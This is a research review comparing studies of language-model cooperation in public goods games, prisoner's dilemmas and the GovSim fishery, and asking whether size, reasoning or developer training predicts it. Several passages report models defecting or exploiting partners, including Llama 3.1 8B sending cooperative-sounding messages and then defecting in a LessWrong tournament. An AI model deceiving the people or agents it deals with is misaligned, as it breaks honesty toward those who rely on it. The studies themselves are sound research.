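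Average earnings were 3,932 points for the all-GPT-4o groups and 740 for the all-o1 groups. These figures appear to be each group's total gain on top of the 4,000 points it received over the ten rounds. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so constant cooperation would gain 4,000, and the two results correspond to cooperation rates of 98% and 19%. Including the points they received, the groups finished with about 7,900 and 4,700. The GPT-4o groups therefore gained about five times as much but finished with only about two-thirds more points. The earnings aren't separate evidence, because they follow directly from the cooperation rates.

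This was a repeated game only in a limited sense. To keep the models from planning around the last round, Li and Shirado did not tell them beforehand that the game would have multiple rounds. After each round, the prompt reported the result and said that the same group would play again. A player in this position can respond to earlier rounds but has little reason to cooperate for the sake of later ones, so it isn't surprising that o1 kept playing much as it did in a single round.

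### Public goods with punishment

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a longer game that gave the models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds. In each round, every copy chose one of two institutions, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that institution's project. The contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and divided among the institution's members. In one of the institutions, members could then use another 20 tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three.

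If every agent contributed all its tokens, each would get 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed. But when all seven share a project, an agent gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes. Punishment creates a second dilemma, because each agent would rather let another pay for it.

The prompt gave the rules and the history without suggesting a goal. Each agent saw its own choices and reasons from the previous five rounds, so unlike GPT-4 in Akata and colleagues' games, it could follow a plan from one round to the next. The other agents' actions were shown under labels that changed every round, so an agent could respond to the group's behaviour but couldn't retaliate against a particular member.

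In the table, a free-ride is a contribution of five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Mean contribution (of 20) | Free-rides | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.71 | 0% | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.88 | 0% | 41.40 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.34 | 0% | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0% | 48.07 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.57 | 30% | 36.95 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.07 | 0% | 41.47 |
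| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.28 | 7% | 43.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 51% | 43.49 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 69% | 39.83 |

The first four are ordinary models and the rest are reasoning models. The ordinary models all contributed more than any of the reasoning models and never free-rode. Llama's average was slightly above the 18.3 tokens that people contributed in the human experiment the design is based on.

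Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four patterns of play. The ordinary models increasingly cooperated. o1-mini cooperated less and less, abandoning the institution with sanctions and ending at zero contributions. o3-mini at low and medium reasoning kept contributing around ten tokens, whatever happened. o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning swung between cooperating and defecting. This last pattern is much less certain than the others because the researchers could afford only one run of each model that showed it, compared with five for each of the rest.

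The three o3-mini rows fit poorly with the view that more reasoning means less cooperation. They show one model at three reasoning settings, and its average contribution rose with each increase in reasoning. Its earnings fell, however, and at the high setting it earned less than the 40 tokens it would have received if nobody had contributed. Punishment is the likely reason, since it gave 0.22 punishments per reward at the low setting and 0.88 at the high one. The high setting had only one run, so this is at most a hint, but the problem there looks like wasteful punishment rather than simple free-riding.

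GPT-4o mini is another reason not to equate contributions with success. It contributed more than GPT-4o but earned almost seven tokens less per round. It also earned less than three of the reasoning models did.

The researchers also had GPT-4o classify the reasons the agents gave. Cooperative arguments were 63 percentage points more common among agents that cooperated more over time than among those that defected more. The latter more often appealed to equilibrium play or free-riding. One o1-mini agent wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

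One of Llama's quoted reasons for contributing supports the view that more capable models cooperate less. Llama wrote that contributing all its tokens would maximise the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. But contributing everything would not maximise its own payoff unless doing so also attracted rewards or encouraged the others to contribute, which Llama mentioned as a possibility. Some of its cooperation may therefore have come from not fully understanding the dilemma, a mistake that a better reasoner would be less likely to make.

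The contrast between Llama and o1-mini largely held when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the game's parameters and wording. Whether it extends to other reasoning models is less clear. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) also finds that o1-mini and o3-mini are self-interested by default, but it puts Qwen2.5-7B, a small non-reasoning model, in the same group. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek's models pursued the collective good even when doing so left them worse off, so neither size nor reasoning separates the self-interested models from the others.

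### Defection without reasoning

*CoopEval*, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, tests six models, most of them more recent: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the much older GPT-4o. They played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds, and the traveler's dilemma. In this last game, two players each name a price between 2 and 5 dollars, and whoever names the lower price gains at the other's expense. Each player therefore wants to undercut the other, and if both reason this through, they end up with 2 dollars each when they could have had 5.

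In one-shot games, the five newer models defected regardless of size or reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues report one exception, GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in three of the dilemmas and about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

This result looks even worse for cooperation than those of the earlier studies, but it weakens the claim that reasoning causes defection. Gemini 3 Flash defected even without reasoning, when it was instructed to give only its decision. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models, including those that don't reason, on text that earlier models produced while reasoning. If so, a new model may have learned the conclusion and no longer need to write out the steps.

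However, the *CoopEval* prompt told every model to maximise its own points. A model that defected was following that instruction, so its defection is weak evidence of what it would do if it could choose its own aim. GPT-4o's results suggest that this may matter a lot. Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma pays 300, 200, 100 and 0 points, which are the *CoopEval* payoffs multiplied by a hundred. GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of trials there but about half the time in *CoopEval*, where it was both told to maximise its own points and asked to reason step by step.

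GPT-4o's remaining cooperation does not look like kindness either, because in some answers it correctly identified the dominant move and then picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

### How much repetition restores

Tewolde and colleagues reply to the pessimistic view that selfish players can still cooperate if the rules reward it. They tested several such rules, including repetition. After each round the game continued with probability 0.8, for an average of five rounds, and models could see the previous three. This probability is well above the minimum needed for cooperation to benefit selfish players in these games.

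The scores below are averages over the four dilemmas, scaled so that zero is what players earn if everyone defects and one is what they earn if everyone fully cooperates.

| Rule | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, whose own records are visible | 0.32 | not measured |
| New partners, with their earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | not measured |
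| A mediator who can play on the players' behalf | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn the most. This changes how common each model is, but not how any model behaves. In one-shot games, this competition drives out the more cooperative models and leaves everybody slightly worse off. In repeated games, models that cooperate with each other come to dominate, and the score rises almost to its maximum.

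More capable models did not do worse in repeated games. GPT-4o, the oldest model, and Qwen3-30B, the cheapest, had the lowest average payoffs, at 0.50 and 0.54. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.65 without reasoning and 0.63 with it. The margins of error are far wider than these gaps, so the results don't establish a ranking, but they also don't support the idea that reasoning makes models do worse in repeated games.

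When the models met a new partner every round and could see that partner's record, they kept only about half of the improvement from repeated play with a fixed partner. When they could also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, they kept less than a third, although the difference between these two versions is within the margin of error. In theory, a record can sustain cooperation as well as a fixed partner can, because a player who defects will later meet partners who know about it.

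Even with access to their partners' records, the models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history, which is the opposite of rewarding good behaviour. They did punish defection, defecting 80 to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. Qwen3-30B earned the most in both versions with changing partners, and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned the least, so the failure to reward cooperation doesn't track ability in any simple way.

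GPT-5.2 then judged which of fifteen justifications appeared in each model's written reasoning. In the one-shot games, almost no answers mentioned trust or the common good. When the rules rewarded cooperation, the most frequent reasons were still maximising one's own points and playing an equilibrium. With a fixed partner, models also often wrote about trust or about influencing what the partner would do next. Written reasons don't prove what produced a decision, and models told to maximise their points could be expected to cite self-interest. But the reasons fit the behaviour, because much the same calculation leads to defecting in a one-shot game and cooperating with a partner who will return.

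If that is right, then the pessimists are right about how habitual cooperation disappears but underestimate what can replace it. Self-interested cooperation should also last better than habitual cooperation in a competitive market, as the selection results suggest. But it will probably stop as soon as it no longer benefits the model or the model fails to recognize the benefit.

### Newer models with selfish instructions

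The February 2026 version of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports more directly that newer models tend to produce worse results for the group when agents put individual gain first. This claim needs care because a later version of the paper compares a different set of models and does not draw that conclusion.

In both versions, a model writes a strategy for the whole game instead of choosing its moves round by round. Each strategy becomes a short computer program, and the researchers let many of these programs play each other. In February they asked each model for 512 collective strategies and 512 exploitative ones for each of three dilemmas. This let them study groups of up to 256 players.

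The February version covers three recent models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini) and three others (DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B). In a public goods game with only exploitative strategies, Claude's programs defected throughout and earned the minimum. In a game where players share a resource that can run out, the three recent models came close to the worst possible result unless most of the strategies were collective, while Llama and Mistral did better.

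Willis and colleagues note that this agrees with the finding that reasoning can harm cooperation, but also that the models differ in many other ways. The models come from six developers, so none can be compared with an older version of itself. The best performer in the public goods game was R1, a reasoning model, whose programs did well for the group even when all of them were meant to be exploitative.

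Mistral may have had better results only because it failed to follow instructions to exploit others, and so did less damage. Its exploitative and collective strategies were nearly identical, while Claude's differed widely in two of the three games. The researchers also dropped the strategy descriptions that Llama and Mistral failed to turn into working programs, which probably left a simpler set of strategies. The February results therefore support the modest claim that some recent models, when told to exploit others, do it more thoroughly than some older or smaller ones.

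The later version compares Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and the results depend on the developer and the game. Gemini's selfish strategies did the least harm in the public goods game, while Claude's did the least harm in a game where half the players must contribute to avert a disaster. All three are recent models from their developers' cheaper lines, so comparing them can't show a trend from old to new.

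Group size had a large effect too. In a simulation where users copy whoever is earning more, groups of four playing the public goods game ended up with 65% of the possible benefit from cooperation, and groups of 64 with 4%. In a group of 64, no single player can do much to reward or punish another. Repetition alone therefore doesn't guarantee the good outcome in *CoopEval*, whose games have only two or three players.

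### Whether reasoning training counts as scale

Parameter count does not explain why GPT-4o's cooperation fell by almost two-thirds when it wrote fifteen steps of reasoning instead of none, because the model had the same number of parameters in both cases. The same is true of o3-mini at its three settings. The sizes of o1 and GPT-4o are undisclosed, and Li and Shirado assume only that models released close together by the same developer share much of their training.

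None of these studies compares different sizes of one model family under controlled conditions. The closest comparison is between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in the game with punishment, where GPT-4o mini contributed slightly more and earned less. Llama, at 70 billion parameters, contributed more than either, but it comes from another developer. The one-shot games in *CoopEval* are uninformative about size because almost every model defects in them. Affonso found that cooperation fell across successive generations of OpenAI's small models, but this compares generations, not sizes.

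Reasoning makes a model more capable, so the evidence on reasoning is relevant to the usual claim that more capable models cooperate less. That evidence is strongest for ordinary and reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025, in one-shot games with no instruction about goals. In *CoopEval*, turning reasoning on or off made little difference to how much the newer models cooperated.

### From one round to many

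Defection in one-shot games is a poor predictor of how models play repeated games, as the theory of games with an uncertain end would suggest. The models in *CoopEval* scored 0.07 in one-shot dilemmas and 0.59 when they played the same partner repeatedly.

Two of DeepSeek's models also cooperated more in repeated games than in one-shot games, though the comparison is across studies. V3 contributed in only 23% of Li and Shirado's one-shot public goods games, against 96% for GPT-4o. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' fifteen-round game, V3 never free-rode and gave 72% of its tokens, slightly more than GPT-4o did. R1 contributed in none of the one-shot games. Willis and colleagues' public goods game has exactly the same incentives as the one-shot game when there are four players, but it lasts twenty rounds. R1's strategies cooperated in it even when the prompt asked for exploitation. The studies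 also differ in their prompts and procedures, so the length of the game may not be the only cause.

The main evidence that more capable models cooperate less comes from the o1 models, which cooperated little in both experiments. But Li and Shirado's players did not know in advance that there would be further rounds, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' players could not recognise each other from one round to the next. Neither experiment gave o1 both a known partner and a stated chance of meeting again. In theory, a selfish player has the most to gain from cooperating under those conditions.

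## The view that larger models cooperate more

The theory of repeated games also gives a reason to expect larger models to cooperate more. The benefit of cooperating comes only in later rounds, so a player has to track its partner's moves, predict the partner's responses, and value future points. A weak model may fail at any of these and take the most points it can get in the current round. A stronger model should manage all three, and would then cooperate even if its only goal were to maximize its own score.

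This argument implies only that stronger models will cooperate when doing so raises their own payoff, not that they will cooperate more overall. A model that keeps cooperating with a player who always defects isn't tracking the history of the game either.

### Five fishermen and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test of this idea, a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of one model play fishermen who share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. A moderator then announces the catches, and the agents discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses for good. A run lasts at most twelve months, but the rules shown to the agents give no end date.

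If the lake holds h tons and the group takes x, the remaining fish double to 2(h − x), so the stock recovers fully as long as x is at most h/2. From a full lake, the group can take 50 tons, or 10 per agent. Agents who keep to that catch get 120 tons each over the year, while agents who empty the lake in the first month average 20.

An agent can still gain by cheating. If one agent takes 20 tons while the other four take 10 each, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. To refill the lake, the group must limit itself to 30 tons the next month, or 6 each. Over the two months, the greedy agent gets 6 tons more than if everyone had taken 10 each month, and each of the others gets 4 tons less. A selfish agent that thinks ahead may therefore take somewhat more than its share, but it gains nothing from ruining a lake that the others are conserving.

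Each agent has instructions to maximise its long-run income and to think step by step before choosing. Agents therefore need patience and arithmetic to survive the year, but not generosity. Piatti and colleagues also wrote two versions with the same mathematics but different stories, one about shepherds on a shared pasture and one about factories on a river. They ran all three versions five times per model, and the table gives the share of these fifteen runs that lasted twelve months.

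| Family | Survival rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B: 0%; 13B: 0%; 70B: 0% |
| Llama 3 | 8B: 0%; 70B: 0% |
| Mistral | 7B: 0%; 8x7B: 0% |
| Qwen 1.5 | 72B: 0%; 110B: 20% |
| Claude 3 | Haiku: 0%; Sonnet: 0%; Opus: 47% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5: 0%; GPT-4: 7%; GPT-4-turbo: 40%; GPT-4o: 53% |

Piatti and colleagues conclude that only the largest and most powerful models reach a sustainable outcome. Their table supports "most powerful" better than "largest". Every Llama run collapsed in the first month, even though the biggest Llama 2 model has ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Qwen is the only family with published sizes in which the bigger model survived more often.

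Survival rose from one generation of OpenAI's models to the next, while the price of running them fell. Piatti and colleagues estimated that a twelve-month run cost $30 with GPT-4, $11 with GPT-4-turbo and $5 with GPT-4o. If price reflects size, survival rose as the models got smaller.

Success also depended on the scenario. GPT-4-turbo survived all five fishery runs, one of the five river runs and none of the pasture runs. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves only fish, whereas the shepherds have to think about both sheep and grass.

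GPT-4o had the best record in GovSim, where it reasoned step by step, but writing out its reasoning removed most of its cooperation in Li and Shirado's one-shot game. Self-interested reasoning can explain both results, and it could also explain those in *CoopEval*.

### What if everybody did that?

Piatti and colleagues suspected that most models failed because they didn't work out what would happen if all five agents took as much as they did. They added a sentence to each agent's memory based on universalization, the moral test of asking "What if everybody does that?" In the fishery, they told each agent that the stock would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a certain number of tons. The program fills in the correct number, so the agents also get the answer to the game's main calculation.

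Adding the sentence lengthened survival by an average of four months across the models tested. Without it, no Llama or Mistral model averaged more than 1.2 months in any version. The next table gives the average number of months survived with the sentence, for the families with published sizes.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
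| Llama 2 70B | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.0 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 12.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 10.6 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The largest model in each family outlasted the smallest in eleven of the twelve comparisons, though sometimes by very little. In the exception, Llama 3 70B collapsed at once on the pasture, while the 8B version averaged 5.6 months. These results are better evidence for an effect of parameter count than the original ones, in which nearly all the open models did as badly as possible. But they mostly show how well a model uses a number that someone else has calculated for it.

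Piatti and colleagues also tested four of the necessary skills separately, with 150 problems for each. A model's score at choosing a sustainable catch on its own accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models, which is unsurprising because that skill is so close to the game itself. The score for working out the safe catch from a belief about what the others will do accounted for 82%, which is more informative.

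Even the best models chose a sustainable catch at most 30% of the time when they acted alone. When Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion from the full game, the four most successful models overused the resource by 22% more. Stronger models may therefore do better in GovSim partly because they negotiate well, which they couldn't do in most of the experiments described so far.

### Newer models in GovSim

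*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery simulation with only three runs per model, and the same models passed and failed as in the original study. Among the models it added, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion at a time, sustained the fishery in every run and nearly reached the maximum catch. The fishery collapsed within about a month with GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen 2.5 models.

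GPT-4o-mini collapsed immediately without the universalization sentence, but lasted twelve months with a perfect score when it was included. Both Llama 3 models also survived every run with the sentence, so the gap between them in the original fishery results did not reappear.

When Curvo and colleagues mixed models, one GPT-4o-mini agent did no lasting harm to a group with four DeepSeek-V3 agents. It overfished in the first month, then cut its catch after the others proposed a limit. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three survived the year, and with three or four, the fish stock collapsed almost at once. Good advice came too late to help these groups because the agents make their first catch before their first discussion. Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent also failed, lasting 3.7 months on average.

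*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tests much more recent models in a variant of GovSim in which agents govern themselves. The results below are for one version of the game, with the models' thinking mode on. Each pair lists the smaller or cheaper model first.

| Pair | Average rounds | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | 7.8, 10.8 | 39%, 62% |
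| GPT-5.4 Nano, Mini | 7.6, 10.2 | 42%, 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, 122B | 2.8, 9.8 | 19%, 54% |
| Mistral Small 4, Large 3 | 9.4, 8.6 | 38%, 44% |

The larger model used the resource more efficiently in all four pairs and lasted longer in three. The margins of error are wide, and only the Qwen gap in efficiency clearly exceeds them. On average, more agents survived to the end with the larger model in two pairs, and fewer did in the other two. Overall, the larger models seem to have a modest advantage, though none of them has mastered the task.

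### A tournament of more than 100 models

*LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong that has not been peer reviewed, makes a much broader comparison. It describes a round-robin of more than 100 models, with about 10,000 games in total. With 100 models, that is about two games per pair and 200 per model, enough to measure each model's defection rate to within roughly seven percentage points. Within a series, models defected less as parameter counts rose. The post's text gives neither the defection rates for particular model sizes nor the number of rounds in a game.

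Unlike in the silent games above, the players exchanged messages before deciding whether to submit evidence against their partner. The post singles out GLM-4.5, which often secured draws through persuasion. Larger models might defect less because they keep their word more often, or because they are better at getting the other player to agree to cooperate.

The game may also not be a prisoner's dilemma. A player who informs on a silent partner goes free, two silent players get a short sentence, and two informers both get the longest possible one. If that is longer than the sentence for a betrayed partner, a player who expects to be betrayed does better to stay silent, so defection is not a dominant strategy, as it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Larger models could then defect less simply because they are better at playing this different game.

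However, the smaller versions in a series usually ranked higher under the tournament's scoring, in which a player can win a game only by defecting against a partner who cooperates. Llama 3.1 8B defected almost every time, often after sending messages that suggested it would cooperate, and won more than 60% of its games.

### Small models that always cooperate

Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, found the opposite tendency in small models. They tested five open models, including versions of Falcon, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The fifth was Microsoft's Phi Mini MoE. Each model played 100 rounds against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The partner stayed the same in one condition, while in the other the researchers told each model in its prompt that the partner would keep changing.

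Gao and Raffo compared the models with people who had played the same game in an earlier experiment. The people cooperated more with a fixed partner (56.1% of rounds) than with changing ones (28.5%), as theory predicts. Qwen cooperated in every round of both conditions. Gemma's cooperation rate fell only from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with changing ones, and Falcon's stayed above 87% in both conditions. Phi's rose from 28% with a fixed partner to 50% with changing ones, and Llama also cooperated more with changing partners.

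The study seems to have only one 100-round trial per model and condition, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the differences between models of similar size are far too large to be noise. Small models can also sustain cooperation, since Qwen, Gemma and Falcon did so for 100 rounds.

Llama 3.1 8B took part in both this study and the LessWrong tournament. It almost always defected in the tournament. In this study, where it had a fixed partner, it earned 240 points, which corresponds to cooperating in about 70% of rounds if both copies cooperated equally often. The model is the same size in both, so the difference must come from the rules, the wording or the chance to talk.

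### A choice or a fixed response

Qwen's perfect record doesn't show that it chose to cooperate. Two grim-trigger players or two players who always cooperate would produce the same 100 rounds. Two models that always pick the first option would too, because the prompt listed the cooperative move, blue, before yellow. Gao and Raffo did not measure how the models responded to defection, and Qwen's opponent never defected.

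*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested whether open models favour the first option listed by swapping the order of the options in a ten-round dilemma. One model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. The game was otherwise unchanged, so most of that model's apparent cooperation came from a preference for the first option.

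Another check is to vary how much of the history a model sees. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Gemma 3 12B cooperated at least 99.9% of the time in one of the dilemmas whether it saw no earlier rounds or 80, which looks like a fixed response. By contrast, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 99% with one earlier round to 25% with 80. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that keeping track of more history leads to more cooperation.

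Llama 4 Scout's answers in another of these dilemmas are hard to interpret as choices. It cooperated less than 1% of the time when shown two earlier rounds, 99% when shown three and never when shown five. A researcher who tested only one of these history lengths could have concluded that the model almost always cooperates or that it almost never does.

### Incompetence and intent

A model can also defect either because it fails to see that cooperation would serve its own goal or because it understands the game and expects to gain by defecting. Both kinds of defection produce the same cooperation rate, but they need different remedies. Better reasoning should help a model that defects by mistake and may make a deliberate defector more effective.

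GPT-4o-mini's collapse in the fishery looks more like incompetence than deliberate defection. In the runs by Curvo and colleagues, every agent finished with exactly 20 tons, so the five had almost certainly divided the whole lake equally in the first month. The split was fair but left no fish to breed. When told how much they could safely catch, the agents kept to that figure perfectly. A deliberate defector would already have known the figure and had little reason to change, although the sentence that gave it may also have worked as a hint about how to behave.

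One GPT-4o-mini agent in a mixed group gave a more selfish reason for taking 20 tons: "I thought it might help me get ahead". It then agreed to a limit of 10 if the others did the same. An explanation given afterwards is weaker evidence than the smaller catches that followed.

Piatti and colleagues tested the effect of deliberate greed by adding a newcomer to four GPT-4o agents that had had three months to agree on limits. The newcomer was prompted to want only to make money and not to care if the fish ran out. Survival across the three versions fell from 53% to 33%. Groups of five Llama agents with neutral instructions never survived, so incompetence reduced survival more than deliberate greed did here.

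But poor arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. Curvo and colleagues also wrote a version in which housemates must clear away growing piles of rubbish, and they describe it as mathematically equivalent to the fishery. Llama 3 8B collapsed after two months in the fishery but lasted all twelve in this version, as did GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models are more averse to losses than attracted by gains. A simpler possibility is that the models have learned from ordinary writing that people catch fish and share chores, and only sharing chores happens to sustain the group.

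*Nicer Than Humans* checks that a model understands the rules and can read the record of earlier rounds before interpreting its moves. It then pairs the model with opponents that defect at random, some more often than others. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than they defected only when the opponent rarely defected. These older models were therefore responding to their partners, which a cooperation rate from self-play can't show.

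Changing the payoffs gives a stricter test. Bin Tareaf includes a version of the repeated dilemma in which cooperation always earns more than defection. A model that defects for gain should cooperate in this version, while one that has memorised defection as the standard answer will keep defecting. A model that always cooperates would pass even if it ignored the payoffs, so models also need to be tested against a partner that always defects.

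Bin Tareaf also applied this approach to a bargaining game, in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Under the changed rules, the second player always received 40 points for rejecting, so only offers above 40 were worth accepting. Of twelve open models, one set its cut-off for accepting offers correctly, two moved theirs part of the way, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three had no cut-off. The model that set it correctly was the only one with reasoning training, which may be a better guide than parameter count to whether a model chooses its moves for their payoffs.

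## The view that training matters more than size

If neither size nor reasoning reliably predicts how a model plays, the developer's training may predict it better. On this view, language models learn mathematics and game theory from largely the same text, so they should be about equally good at strategy. Each developer then trains its models further with its own methods and data, partly to make them helpful and considerate. Models should therefore differ mainly in how much they cooperate, and those differences should depend on the developer rather than the parameter count.

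Affonso makes the fullest case for this view in a single-author preprint from April 2026, but the evidence for a developer effect is weaker than Affonso suggests.

### Seven developers and 38 games

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including auctions and bargaining. The models did about equally well in some categories. Coordination rates ran from 62 to 85%, and scores for strategic depth, based on guessing games and similar tests of how many steps ahead a player reasons, ran from 0.54 to 0.90. Cooperation rates varied much more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

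Affonso calls this a 48-fold difference, but ratios get very large when the smaller number is close to zero. GPT-5 Nano defected only 3.5 times as often as Claude Opus 4.6. A fairer measure is the coefficient of variation, the spread of the scores divided by their average. It is 0.06 for coordination, 0.11 for strategic depth and about 0.5 for cooperation, so the models do differ far more in cooperation than in the other two.

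The cooperation rates cover ten games, although one of the paper's figures labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates. Four of the games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three are public goods games, and the other three involve a shared resource, a restaurant bill and a bar that may be too crowded. It isn't obvious which choice counts as cooperation in the bar game. Two of the prisoner's dilemmas fail the condition that 2R > T + S. With payoffs of 7, 3, 1 and 0, two players who take turns exploiting each other each average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 from steady cooperation.

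Affonso tested the models in two groups. Sixteen models, most of them cheaper, played one another, copies of themselves and simple scripts such as tit-for-tat, with five trials for each combination of game and opponent. Nine frontier models played only the scripts, with one trial each. The table gives each model's cooperation rate.

| Developer | Cheaper group | Frontier group |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5: 39.8%; Haiku 4.5 with thinking: 39.3% | Sonnet 4.5: 69.0%; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9%; Opus 4.5: 70.4%; Opus 4.6: 71.5% |
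| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3%; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5%; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1%; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3%; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% | GPT-4.1: 53.7%; GPT-5.3: 23.0%; GPT-5.4: 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3%; 2.5 Flash: 28.5%; 2.5 Flash with thinking: 26.5%; 3 Flash: 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2%; 3.1 Pro: 35.7% |
| DeepSeek | V3: 31.0%; R1: 36.6% | – |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B: 19.9% | – |
| Mistral | Ministral 14B: 37.5% | – |
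| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Flash: 49.4% | – |

People who think larger models cooperate more can point to the gap between Haiku and the bigger Claude models, or between GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.4. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, which could suggest that progress makes models more selfish. But the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%, which people who think training matters most can cite in reply.

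### Developer or price tier

Affonso writes that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning or generation does, and cites a supplementary table. But the table only lists averages and ranges for each developer, with no regression or other comparison of the four factors. According to the supplement, there are too few models per developer for formal tests. Some of the averages also don't match the rates for individual models. For example, the rates for Anthropic's six models average 60.2%, but the table gives 55.2%.

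The 25 published rates allow a rough version of the missing analysis. The next table shows how much of the between-model variance in cooperation each way of grouping the models accounts for. Random groups also account for some of it, especially when there are many small groups, so the last column gives the average for random groups of the same sizes.

| Models | Grouped by | Share of variance | Average for random groups |
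|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 | Developer | 40% | 25% |
| All 25 | Cheaper or frontier | 36% | 4% |
| 9 frontier | Developer | 69% | 25% |
| 16 cheaper | Developer | 26% | 40% |

Grouping all 25 models by developer accounts for slightly more of the variation in their published rates than splitting them into cheaper and frontier models, but only because it creates seven groups instead of two. Three of the seven contain a single model, so the group average automatically matches that model's rate. The published rates therefore don't support the claim that developer matters more than size, although they don't establish the reverse either, because the cheaper and frontier models also faced different opponents.

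The strongest evidence for a developer effect comes from the nine frontier models, which all faced scripted opponents. The four Claude models cooperated 69.0% to 71.5% of the time, while no OpenAI or Google model exceeded 56.2%. But the Claude models are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

Among the cheaper models, grouping by developer predicts cooperation less well than an average random grouping does, because OpenAI's and Google's small models changed so much between generations. How a developer trained a particular model may still explain that model's cooperation, but a buyer who knew only that a small model came from OpenAI would know very little about how it plays.

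Affonso found a similar pattern in the words the models used to explain their choices. Anthropic's Claude models wrote much like one another and mentioned fairness two to three times as often as other developers' models did. Each of OpenAI's cheaper models wrote more like another developer's models than like OpenAI's other models. When Anthropic's models were excluded, models from the same developer were no more alike than models from different developers.

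Affonso suggests that Anthropic's method, which trains a model to follow written principles, may shape behaviour more consistently than the human ratings other developers use. Affonso acknowledges that the data can't show this. The developers also differ in many other ways, including the undisclosed sizes of their models.

### How the models respond to their partners

A model's cooperation rate depends on its partners' tendencies as well as its own. The reciprocation and forgiveness rates partly separate the two. The last column below shows how often each model's partner had cooperated in the previous round, calculated from the round counts Affonso reports.

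| Model | Reciprocation | Forgiveness | Partner had just cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 6.1% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 62.9% | 5.6% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 35.0% | 5.9% | 32% |
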